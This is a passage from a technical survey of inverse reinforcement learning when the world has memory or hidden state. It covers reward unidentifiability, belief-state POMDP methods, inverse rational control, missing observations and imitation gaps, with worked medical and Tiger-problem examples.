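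Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is probably much more complex than the three false ones, because a realistic account of human planning would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Their main argument does not depend on this conjecture, since the observer cannot use simplicity to identify the true pair even if all the pairs are equally simple. It does depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a very short description.

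Universal IRL partly avoids the problem by fixing the planner. The first false pair is then equivalent to a device. The second remains possible, because a competent planner also follows π if the reward is given only for following π. The reversed doctor can remain possible too. In the formula for two actions, a goal that matches none of the doctor's actions has the same likelihood as one that matches all of them, because the prior treats error rates near 1 and near 0 as equally likely. If each visit is independent of the others, a goal and its opposite therefore fit equally well. A prior that favours low error rates would fix this.

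*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) finds the same symmetry in a different measure, based on how much better a utility function predicts behaviour than chance does. A mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away. The paper notes that multiplying the score by a sign would distinguish the last two.

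An observer who knows how the expert plans may still not know what the expert believes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much this matters, even for an ideal agent. They build a "dogmatic" prior around any computable policy π. This prior puts most of its weight on a world that looks ordinary while the agent follows π but gives zero reward, the lowest possible, forever after any other action. The rest of the weight goes to the agent's ordinary beliefs.

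Suppose the ordinary beliefs get about 1% of the weight and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Departing from π is then worth at most about 0.01, even if the ordinary beliefs predict the maximum reward for it. Following π is worth whatever the ordinary beliefs predict for it, say 0.3, so the agent follows π. The agent never learns from experience that this is a mistake, because the two kinds of world look identical until it departs from π.

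If the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is optimal under some prior of this sort. For example, a doctor who always prescribes the mild drug may want patients to have normal blood pressure. But the doctor would behave the same way if they wanted patients to be dizzy and believed that prescribing anything else would bring lasting disaster.

A dogmatic prior is about as complex as the policy built into it, so requiring simple beliefs has the same weakness as requiring simple rewards. If the policy is "always prescribe the mild drug", the extra complexity is tiny.

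Leike and Hutter mention an important exception for MDPs where the agent can always get back to any state. In these MDPs, a Bayesian agent eventually acts almost optimally if it becomes patient enough over time. It can recover from any mistake, so it can find out whether its fears are justified. Recovery isn't guaranteed in general history-dependent environments, because an action may permanently close off part of the future.

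*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can ease the problem, for example through Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and acts on it for a while. An observer studying a doctor cannot add exploration the way someone building an agent can. Leike and Hutter also warn that guarantees of this kind can require actions that the agent expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

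### Measuring how well a policy serves a goal

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that deals with several of these false explanations. It asks how hard it would be to serve a goal as well as the expert does. In the version for Kosoy's alignment proposal PreDCA, the weight of a utility function U is

weight(U) ∝ 2^−K(U) / P( a random policy serves U at least as well as the expert )

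where K(U) is the length of the shortest description of U, and random policies come from randomly written programs. PreDCA would have an AI system identify the people who brought it into being, infer their utility functions in this way and act on them.

For illustration, suppose the expert's real goal takes 50 bits to describe, the expert's policy takes 320 bits, and a random policy serves the real goal as well as the expert with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰. The weights are then roughly:

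| Possible goal | Bits to describe it | Chance that a random policy does as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real goal | 50 | 2⁻³⁰⁰ | 2²⁵⁰ |
| Doing whatever the expert does | 320 | 2⁻³²⁰ | 1 |
| Nothing matters | almost 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The opposite of the real goal | 50 | almost 1 | 2⁻⁵⁰ |

Encoding the expert's policy in the goal offers no advantage, because the goal becomes as complex as the policy. The opposite of the expert's goal is also a poor candidate, because almost any policy would achieve it better than a competent expert's does.

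The real goal's lead is this large only if the goal is difficult to serve well. A short program can always find the best policy for a goal by trying everything. If random policies could run that program without penalty, the chance in the first row would be much higher. An earlier version of Kosoy's measure therefore penalises policies for computing time as well as length. It also penalises complicated beliefs, which removes the advantage of a dogmatic prior.

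This is a better answer than simplicity alone, but it does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. The measure assumes that experts are good at getting what they want, which is an assumption about the planner. It could mislead an observer about someone who reliably puts things off or misjudges risks. Simple behaviour, such as the alternating doctor's, also provides little evidence for the measure to use. And nobody can compute the shortest description of a goal in general, so any practical version would have to approximate it.

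### Watching the expert in several environments

More evidence can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that, in an MDP, an expert's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, as does its behaviour under two different discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this idea. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple way to see when two environments are not enough. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward, no behaviour in those environments can distinguish the new reward from the true one.

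Two environments are not enough when the reward depends on history. Return to the three visits and the 42 reward numbers, and suppose the doctor works in several clinics where the drugs have different effects. The doctor and the observer both know these effects, and the doctor's reward and discount factor stay the same. At the last visit, there is no future to consider, so the doctor should make the same choices in every clinic after the same history. A new clinic can therefore reveal more about the reward only through the 5 histories at the first two visits. If the clinics differ enough, the count is:

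| Clinics | Numbers observed | Reward numbers fixed | Checks left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 2 | 42 | 26 | 16 |
| 3 | 63 | 31 | 32 |

Data from more clinics can check the inferred reward but cannot determine any more of it. The 11 numbers that remain undetermined are harmless. One is a constant reward that the doctor receives whatever happens, and the other ten change only when rewards arrive. For example, the reward for prescribing drug A may arrive today or next month. Because the history permanently records the prescription, the total reward can be the same either way, in every clinic.

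The last column matters more than the third. No behaviour in a single clinic could refute the claim that the doctor has an objective, but a doctor who acts differently in two clinics at the last visit, after the same history, does refute it. A second clinic also helps rule out a reward for simply taking the doctor's usual actions. That reward predicts the same choices in both clinics, while a doctor who wants normal readings will respond to the drugs' effects.

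These counts apply when the observer knows how the doctor would act after all 21 histories in every clinic, and the doctor's beliefs about the drugs are correct. A doctor who has not heard that the drugs differ will act the same everywhere and may seem not to care about their effects. If the observer can find out what the doctor believes, by asking or by giving the doctor the information, the dogmatic explanations are also much easier to rule out.

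Ideally, the observer would choose the environments in which the expert acts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that observing optimal behaviour under all possible transition probabilities determines a Markov reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. In a world with memory, an experimenter cannot return a patient to the start of treatment, but can show a doctor the same written case history many times, with different facts about the drugs each time. If doctors decide on paper as they do in the clinic, this would let the observer see repeated choices after the same history.

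Even an observer who can run any experiment cannot determine how rational the expert is. For example, a doctor who wants patients to be ill but always plans for the opposite outcome would behave like a good doctor in every experiment.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can provide them. They call these normative assumptions, and people make them constantly. If a tired doctor prescribes a drug that makes a patient dizzy, most of us call it a mistake because we assume that doctors do not want their patients to be dizzy. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree in such judgements, so they must share some of these assumptions.

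Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, with a few assumptions, they can infer the rest from data. That seems reasonable for narrow tasks, where most people can agree on what an expert might want. It is less convincing for human values in general, since they cite evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and within one person over time.

In a world with memory, it is particularly useful to limit which past events can affect the reward. Suppose the drugs' effects depend on the whole history, but the observer assumes that the doctor's reward depends only on the present reading and the drug. This reduces the number of reward values from 42 to four. Behaviour after the 21 histories can fix at most three of them, which leaves at least 18 checks. For instance, at the last visit the doctor should treat all patients with the same reading alike, whatever happened earlier. If the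 doctor doesn't, either the assumption was too narrow or the behavioural model is wrong about how the doctor chooses.

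## What if the state is hidden from the expert too?

Some worlds look non-Markovian only because their state is hidden from both the expert and the observer. This is the best-understood case of memory in IRL. The past matters to the expert only as evidence about the hidden state. An observer who knows how the world works and sees the same evidence can calculate what the expert should believe at every step, and treat those beliefs as the states of an ordinary MDP. The mathematics of IRL extends easily to this MDP, although the computation is much harder.

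### Updating a belief

A belief state b gives each hidden state s a probability b(s), based on the history so far. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum is over the current states s, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o if the new state is s′. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

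The drug gives normal readings in 90% of months for responders and 10% for everyone else. Suppose now that each month one responder in ten permanently stops responding. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 50% chance of being a responder first lowers that to 45% to allow for this change. Then the reading comes back high. Responders have high readings 10% of the time and the others 90%, so the new belief is (0.45 × 0.1)/(0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.9) = 0.045/0.54, or about 8%. A normal reading would have raised it to 88%.

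A belief about the hidden state can make most of a history irrelevant. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes a foraging experiment in which only one of two sites can give food at any moment, and the active site switches at random. A single reward proves that the current site is active, so ten rewards in a row are no more informative than one. A failed attempt is only partial evidence of a switch, because the active site doesn't give food every time.

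Beliefs meet both conditions for an information state. The expected reward of an action is Σ b(s) r(s, a), which depends on the history only through b. The next belief depends only on b, the action and the next observation, and b also gives the probability of that observation. Planning therefore needs only a Bellman equation over beliefs:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where the first sum runs over hidden states and the second over observations.

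This also helps identify the objective, because the reward has only one number for each hidden state and action, and these few numbers must fit the doctor's choices at every belief the doctor holds. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only two hidden states.

### From MDPs to POMDPs

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (2011), Choi and Kim extended the methods of Ng and Russell and of Abbeel and Ng to POMDPs. One of their test problems was Tiger, a standard problem where a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door and +10 for opening the other. Listening has a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time.

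After one growl from the left, the tiger has an 85% chance of being there, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two growls from the left, the chance is 97% and opening that door is worth about 6.7. With the discount factor of 0.75 that Choi and Kim used, the best policy is to listen until one side has two more growls than the other. Someone following this policy only ever holds one of five beliefs, which put the probability that the tiger is on the left at 3%, 15%, 50%, 85% or 97%.

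Choi and Kim first suppose that the observer has the expert's complete policy, written as a flowchart called a finite-state controller. Each node names an action, and each possible observation leads to another node. An observer might have such a policy if, for example, engineers wrote the rules for a telephone dialogue system without stating a reward that those rules maximise.

As in Ng and Russell's method, the expert's policy must be worth at least as much as every alternative, and each comparison is a linear inequality in the reward. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. A POMDP has infinitely many, because a flowchart can have any number of nodes, and each comparison should hold at every belief. Choi and Kim check only the beliefs that the expert reaches, and they try three ways of limiting the alternatives:

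- Change one node of the flowchart, allowing any action there and any next node after each observation.
- Apply one round of dynamic programming, which is guaranteed to find an improvement if the policy is not optimal.
- Redirect a single observation at a time, adding further alternatives only for actions the expert never takes.

The last option relies on a result called the witness theorem, and it avoids a count that grows exponentially with the number of observations as long as the expert uses every action. The difference was large in one of the five test problems:

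| Problem | Hidden states | Observations | Changing a node | Dynamic programming | Redirecting one observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2 | 375 | 75 | 39 |
| 1d Maze | 4 | 2 | 54 | 18 | 12 |
| 5×5 Grid World | 25 | 9 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,044 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 11 | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3,260 |
| Rock Sample | 129 | 2 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 |

Many rewards pass these tests, so Choi and Kim pick one with the same kind of linear program as in the MDP case. In four of the five problems, the best policy for the inferred reward was as good as the expert's by the true reward. In the fifth, Rock Sample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. Knowing the expert's complete policy did not remove the ambiguity there. The expert's policy was optimal for the inferred reward, but so was another policy that fell 13.4 short of the expert's 21.1 by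 the true reward.

Choi and Kim judged the rewards by the policies they produce because a reward numerically closer to the true one can produce a worse policy. In Tiger, a reward at a distance of 6.10 from the true one gave the best policy, worth 1.93. A reward at a distance of 5.73 gave a policy worth only 1.02 because it rewarded listening.

More often, the observer has only a record of the expert's actions and observations. Choi and Kim run the belief update along each record to get a series of beliefs and actions. They then average each feature over the belief and apply Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, using a POMDP planner to find the best policy for each trial reward. The guarantee about matching feature totals still holds. But Choi and Kim want a reward, and they can't recover one that explains a mixture of policies, so they keep the trial reward whose best policy comes closest to the expert's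 totals.

With 2,000 records per problem, the two versions that matched feature totals did as well as the expert on the four smaller problems. On Rock Sample they scored between 17.8 and 20.6, against the expert's 21.1. A third version, which compared the values of policies instead of their feature totals, was less reliable. It scored −26.4 on Rock Sample when the reward had 1,024 features, most of them redundant. According to Choi and Kim, this is because badly wrong weights can still make the difference in value look small.

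### The cost of planning

The Rock Sample problem has 129 hidden states, and its runs took between two and nine hours. Across these experiments, planning took an average of 79% of the computing time. Choi and Kim note that odd trial rewards often have complicated best policies, which take longer to find than the policy for an ordinary task.

Even finding a policy within a given margin of the best is NP-hard in general, as Makino and Takeuchi (2012) note in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*. No known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, so faster computers help only so much. The best policy may also need unlimited memory of past observations, according to Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*. However, Makino and Takeuchi cite a result showing that a planner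 can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if it already has a set of beliefs that closely covers the ones a good policy would reach. Planners such as SARSOP concentrate on beliefs of this kind.

Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, avoid part of the problem by fixing the learner's memory in advance. They still use belief updates to estimate the expert's feature totals, but the learner's policy is a flowchart with a set number of memory nodes. Treating each combination of a hidden state and a memory node as one state gives a larger POMDP, in which the policy needs only the latest observation. In a maze problem, using ten memory nodes increases the number of states from 17 to 161.

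They use the maximum causal entropy model. In an MDP, a learner can choose how often to visit each state and take each action there, and the resulting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also the best overall. With a hidden state, the learner has to behave the same way in states that look the same. Let μ(s) be the discounted frequency of visits to state s, ν(s, a) the frequency of taking action a there, and σ(a | o) the policy. Then

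ν(s, a) = μ(s) · Σ O(o | s) σ(a | o)

where the sum runs over observations. The right-hand side multiplies two unknowns, μ and σ, and this makes the problem nonconvex. Djeumou and colleagues solve a sequence of easier problems instead:

1. Replace the product by a linear approximation around the current policy.
2. Solve the resulting linear program, limiting how far the policy can move.
3. Calculate how often the new policy really visits each state.
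4. If the true objective has not got worse, keep the new policy and allow a larger move next time. Otherwise, return to the old policy and try a smaller move.

This leads to a policy that small changes cannot improve, though it may not be the best one for that amount of memory.

The learner also gets a description of the task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. In the maze, for example, the description requires at least a 90% probability that the learner never enters a bad cell. This requirement would be awkward to express as a reward for each state.

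To test the planner alone, Djeumou and colleagues gave it the true reward. On a pursuit game with 2,081 states, it took 26 seconds to match the score SARSOP reached in the full hour allowed. On a version with 36,361 states, their planner found a good policy, while SARSOP found none within the hour. On small problems, SARSOP was often better. In the maze, for example, it scored 47.8 in a quarter of a second. The new planner scored 46.3 in two seconds with ten memory nodes, and 39.2 with no memory.

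The task description made a large difference to the inference. When the expert could see the whole maze and the learner could not, a learner without the description lost 57% of its performance with no memory and 18% with ten memory nodes. With the description, it lost almost nothing. In a game where the learner must reach an exit without two patrols spotting it, the learner without the description seemed to optimize only for avoiding the patrols and failed the task. With the description, it learned an optimal policy.

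A third test used ten demonstrations of a simulated ground robot driving through a village, modelled with 3,350 states and 944 observations. The description required the learner to stay off gravel until it reached its goal, again with a probability of at least 90%. The learner avoided the gravel when given this rule and drove across it otherwise. But the demonstrator had often driven across gravel too, while the reward that Djeumou and colleagues used for scoring penalised this heavily. The learner avoided gravel because the description required it, so this test is better evidence for the value of extra instructions than for inferring an objective from behaviour.

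### When the observer doesn't know the model

These methods work when the observer knows the transition and observation probabilities, the expert forms correct beliefs from them, and the observer sees everything the expert sees. Researchers have relaxed each condition, usually by relying more heavily on the other two.

Makino and Takeuchi drop the requirement that the observer knows the model, but they assume that the expert knows it, so the expert's choices carry information about the world. If an expert opens a door in Tiger after only two growls, growls must be fairly reliable. They tested their method on 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each, with the tiger's usual position, the reliability of listening on each side and the penalty for meeting the tiger all unknown. For a tiger on the left, the estimated reliability of listening had a typical error of 0.05. Methods that used only the world's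 responses, and ignored the reasons for the expert's choices, had errors of 0.15 to 0.19. The estimated penalty was typically off by about 20 from the true value of 100.

*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) replaces the belief with a small automaton learned from the demonstrations. The observer can then follow the expert's progress without transition probabilities, but still needs to know which events to track.

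### When the expert is wrong about the world

Neuroscientists who study animals usually know how the experiment works, because they designed it, but the animal may not. Inverse rational control assumes that the animal acts sensibly given its own, possibly mistaken, model of the world, and infers both that model and the animal's rewards.

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tested the idea on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable clue about whether food is there. The animal gets a reward of 1 for food, but loses 0.3 each time it presses a button to open a box and 0.2 for each step of travel. It had wrong beliefs about the experiment. For example, food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 per time step, but the animal assumed 0.2, and it thought food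 vanished about twice as fast as it really did.

The observer sees the lights and the actions but not the beliefs. The algorithm starts with a guess at the animal's assumptions and rewards, and uses it to estimate what the animal believed at each moment. It then adjusts the guess to make the recorded actions and the estimated changes in belief more probable, and repeats. Wu and colleagues recovered the simulated animal's assumptions and rewards, but the test was favourable because the animal planned in the way the algorithm assumed. Pitkow later described a harder test with an artificial neural network trained on a similar foraging task. The researchers inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour and then found where its internal activity encoded them.

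Inferring beliefs and rewards together is hard because a wrong belief and an unusual goal can lead to the same action. Suppose two doctors are each deciding whether to give a new patient one month of the drug that works mainly for responders. This time, nobody stops responding. Half of all patients are responders, so the true chance of a normal reading is 50%. A normal month adds 1 to the reward, and the side effects subtract c.

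Doctor A knows these figures and has a penalty of c = 0.6, so the drug is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 to Doctor A. Doctor B wrongly thinks only about 19% of patients are responders, and so puts the chance of a normal reading at 25%. With a penalty of 0.35, the drug is worth 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.1 to Doctor B. Both doctors decline the drug, and under the maximum causal entropy model they decline it equally often. An observer who assumes both doctors' beliefs are correct would infer a penalty of 0.6 for both.

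Patients with different histories can separate the two. Suppose some patients have already taken the drug for a month at another clinic. The doctors then value another month as follows:

| Last month's reading | Doctor A | Doctor B | Penalty inferred for B, assuming correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Normal | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| High | −0.42 | −0.23 | 0.41 |

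Doctor B's penalty seems to change with the patient's history, which suggests that the observer is wrong about B's beliefs. If the observer allows for a mistaken starting belief, a single penalty of 0.35 explains all three rows.

Sometimes even a full history doesn't reveal the expert's objective. Suppose both doctors avoid a drug because it might cause serious harm many years later. One thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000 and counts the harm as 500, while the other thinks the risk is 1 in 100 and counts it as 50. The expected harm is 0.5 either way, and the monthly readings give no information about the risk, so the two will prescribe identically for every patient. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the second doctor is mistaken and would probably want to know. The obvious way to tell them apart is to give both the correct figure and see whose prescriptions change.

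Wu and colleagues limit this kind of confusion by assuming that the animal knows the structure of the task and is wrong only about a few numbers, most of which affect how it responds to the lights or to an empty box. That is a strong assumption outside the laboratory. *Computational elements of natural vision* makes a similar point about people walking over rough ground, where a model of their gaze would need to account for their uncertainty about the terrain as well as their private costs. It recommends starting with laboratory tasks that share the main features of natural ones but let the experimenter control these quantities.

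An expert may also draw the wrong conclusions from the evidence, even with the right model. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) separates the rule that turns observations into beliefs from the rule that turns beliefs into actions, and allows either to be imperfect. An observer can then describe the expert as optimistic or slow to change their mind, instead of attributing every odd choice to the reward or to chance.

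Ignoring evidence can even be sensible. *Frugal inference for control* models an agent that chooses its beliefs and actions together to minimise the sum of its distance from a target, the effort of moving and a penalty on how much information its beliefs carry about the hidden state. If the penalty is large enough, a rational agent will settle for vague beliefs. An observer who assumes the agent updates its beliefs perfectly could easily conclude, wrongly, that it doesn't care much about the target.

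The remaining condition is that the observer sees the expert's evidence. Wu and colleagues could record the coloured lights, but an animal's senses add noise that no experimenter can record. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) handles this by averaging over everything the animal might have sensed. The observer still knows the true state of the experiment, which the animal has to guess.

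## What if the expert sees things the observer does not?

An observer who lacks some of the expert's information can mistake good decisions for errors. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two treatments. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for everyone else. The doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the readings are missing from the dataset. An observer using standard IRL might then conclude that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors act suboptimally. Under the maximum causal entropy model, B would seem better by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, for every patient, including those for whom A is clearly better.

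If the doctors couldn't see the blood pressure either, the observer could work out their belief state from the record, because both sides would have the same evidence. Here the doctors have evidence that the record lacks, so the data fit both doctors who often make mistakes and doctors who know something more. Benac and colleagues note that the choice between these explanations depends on whether we trust the data collection or the doctors more, and they choose to trust the doctors.

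Repeated visits can help show whether doctors' unexpected choices are random mistakes. If doctors mistakenly chose treatment A at a quarter of visits, independently each time, a patient would get A ten times in a row only about once in a million. If many patients do get A every time, their doctors are probably responding to something that persists. That could be low blood pressure, but it could also be a habit of those doctors.

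### How much information would have to be missing?

Benac and colleagues look for the smallest amount of unrecorded information that would make the experts' decisions look nearly optimal. They represent it as an adjustment to each patient's reward:

r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) · zₙ(k, a)

Here x is what the record shows at a visit, and r̄ is a base reward that all patients share. Each μₖ is a possible value of x, and κ is close to 1 when x is near μₖ and falls towards 0 as x moves away. For patient n only, zₙ(k, a) is a bonus or penalty for taking action a when x is near μₖ. The size of the patient's adjustment is the sum of the absolute values of zₙ(k, a) over all k and a.

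The method has two steps:

1. Set every adjustment to zero and fit the base reward with the maximum causal entropy model.
2. Freeze the base reward and find small adjustments that make each patient's recorded treatment look nearly optimal.

Fitting the base reward first keeps the adjustments from explaining anything that the record can already explain. The adjustments must also be added without a scaling factor. If the learner could multiply them by any constant, it could make them arbitrarily small without changing any prediction. Large enough adjustments can explain any behaviour, just as a reward over histories can, so the useful result is how large they need to be.

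In a simulated navigation task, a traveller moved up to a central square and then turned left or right depending on a hidden fact. The observer saw only the traveller's position. Standard IRL predicted nearly every move outside the square but only 67.9% of moves inside it. The adjustments, whose average size was 1.2, raised this to 99.6%. The average size was 1.1 when a single hidden fact governed two turns and 2.7 when each turn had its own hidden fact. The size therefore depended on how much was hidden, not on how many decisions the hidden facts affected.

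Benac and colleagues then used a simulator of brain tumour treatment, with a monthly decision about chemotherapy, and real records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The intensive-care doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. In each case, Benac and colleagues hid some of the measurements from the observer:

| Data | What the observer sees | Accuracy of standard IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size |
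|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour simulator | All but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Tumour simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

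The gains in accuracy are expected, because the method fits each patient's adjustment to the same actions it then predicts. The sizes of the adjustments are better evidence, because they fell when the observer gained useful measurements and barely changed when it gained weak ones. With all the recorded measurements included, the average adjustment for the intensive-care data was still 5.63. Doctors may have seen things at the bedside that nobody wrote down, or they may have disagreed with one another or made mistakes. The method cannot distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that the doctors are nearly optimal.

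An observer with a poor view of the expert is better off than one with no view. Bogert, Gui and Doshi (2022), in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, consider a robot that has noisy sensors or sometimes loses sight of the expert. Their method uses the current reward to estimate what probably happened, refits the reward to those estimates, and repeats. This requires knowing how the sensor readings relate to what actually happened, so an observer who doesn't know that blood pressure matters can't use the method.

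### An expert who already knows the answer

Private information also makes an expert a poor example to follow. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns to pick fruit by imitating people. People can feel whether a fruit is ripe, while the robot can only look. When it is unsure, the robot should turn the fruit around to inspect the other side, but people never do this because they don't need to. An imitation gap is a difference between what the expert and the learner can observe that makes the expert's policy bad for the learner.

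Vuorio and colleagues use a version of the Tiger problem in which the expert knows where the tiger is. The expert always opens the other door, which now hides gold worth 10, and never listens. Across many demonstrations, the expert opens each door half the time. A learner that copies this opens a door at random and earns ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45 on average, ignoring discounting. If listening were perfectly reliable and had a reward of −1, a learner that listened once before choosing would earn 9.

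Matching the expert's feature totals does not solve the problem, because the expert finds gold every time without ever listening, which no policy available to the learner can do.

Knowing the reward would let the learner plan with its own ignorance in mind, but it can't infer the penalty for listening from the demonstrations. An expert who knows where the gold is would not listen whether the penalty was 1 or 50. The learner should listen if the penalty is 1 and leave both doors shut if it is 50.

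Vuorio and colleagues therefore combine the demonstrations with an assumption about that cost. Their method has three phases:

1. Start with a prior over the reward weights and update it on the demonstrations. This gives a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the weights. The hidden context, such as the tiger's position, may differ between demonstrations, so the method infers it for each one.
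2. Rescale the rewards to a fixed range. For the states where the learner could gather information and the expert never went, use a reward of k times the maximum, with a prior over k that the designer chooses.
3. Find the policy that earns the most on average under these rewards, given that the learner starts out not knowing the context and learns about it from its own history.

The third phase is planning over belief states, except that the beliefs are now the learner's and not the expert's.

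In the Tiger experiment, listening was right 85% of the time. The learner listened more and found the gold more often when the average k was close to 1 than when it was lower. At exactly 1, listening earned the same reward as finding the gold, and the learner never opened a door. The learner acted optimally for each assumed k, so its success depended on a value that could not be inferred from the demonstrations.

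Another experiment tested whether inferring the context matters. An expert could reach a goal by two routes, one with a penalty. The better route was usually closed, so the expert mostly took the worse one. IRL that ignored the context learned a reward that did not distinguish between the routes, and the resulting policy did not take the better route even when it was open. A learner that inferred the context did as well as a program trained on the true reward.

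In the last test, the learner saw a maze as an image from above. With a suitable k, it behaved much as it did under a hand-written reward, but without any assumption about k, it began by choosing a door at random. A range of middle values worked, which is encouraging if a designer has only a rough idea of the right value. But Vuorio and colleagues gave the learner the correct rule for updating its beliefs about the context and told it in advance which states were useful for exploring, and both would be harder to supply for a hospital than for a maze.

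### When more history makes imitation worse

A longer history can partly make up for what the learner doesn't see. Take the drug that works mainly for responders, and suppose a doctor has a private test that identifies them. After two high readings on the drug, a learner without the test can be almost certain that the patient isn't a responder, and can then treat the patient nearly as the doctor would.

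But a history also includes past actions. Suppose the doctor changes the prescription at one visit in twenty, when the patient shows signs of trouble. A learner that always repeats the last prescription predicts 95% of the doctor's decisions, but if it were put in charge of a patient, it would never change the prescription. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

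The copycat problem is a special case of causal confusion, which de Haan and colleagues described in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). The learner has access to everything the expert uses, but can't distinguish the inputs that cause the expert's actions from those that merely accompany them. Their remedy is to train policies for many possible sets of causes, then act in the environment to find out which set is right. They saw signs of the problem in natural settings but tested the remedy only in simpler, artificial ones. The copycat paper's method needs no such trials because it targets an input already considered likely to mislead the learner, the previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to steer the learner towards the inputs that matter.

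Learning a reward does not prevent this confusion. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which rewards inferred from people's preferences had the same problem, even with large amounts of data.

Hidden information makes it harder to decide how a learner should use past actions. Ruan and Di (2022) point out in *Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning* that unobserved causes can create misleading correlations through past variables, and that standard methods miss these because they assume an MDP. But a learner that discards a doctor's earlier prescriptions to avoid copying them also loses evidence of what the doctor privately knew.

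Learners may also need help finding the important moments in a long history. Yue (2025) writes in *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* that current robot learning methods typically use only the present observation or those from the last few seconds. Yue used human demonstrations to teach a program which earlier moments matter for which later decisions. This improved learning speed and success rate on Memory Gym, a set of memory games. But these games test recall, so a program could do well on them and still misread its own past actions.

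### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Suppose drug A suits half of all patients and drug B suits the other half. A drug gives normal readings in 80% of months if it suits the patient and 40% if it doesn't. A doctor has a genetic test result that isn't in the record, and each month has a 90% probability of prescribing the suitable drug. A learner studies many of these records until it can predict the doctor's next prescription perfectly from the history.

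While the learner is only watching, its predictions are sound. If the doctor gives a new patient drug A, the odds are 9 to 1 that A suits the patient, because the doctor has seen the test. A high reading after that divides the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3, which leaves them at 3 to 1, so a doctor who continues with A after a bad month probably has a good reason.

Suppose the learner now treats a patient without the test. It picks A effectively at random, and the reading comes back high. If it feeds this history into the same model, the model again gives odds of 3 to 1 that A suits the patient. But the odds should be 1 to 3, because the learner's own choice gives no information about the patient and the high reading is the only evidence.

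Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error a self-delusion. They remove it by treating the learner's actions as interventions. An intervention sets an action from outside, so the action is no longer evidence about whatever would normally have caused it. With θ for the hidden context, a for the action and o for the observation that follows, the two ways of updating are:

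counting the action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

treating it as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

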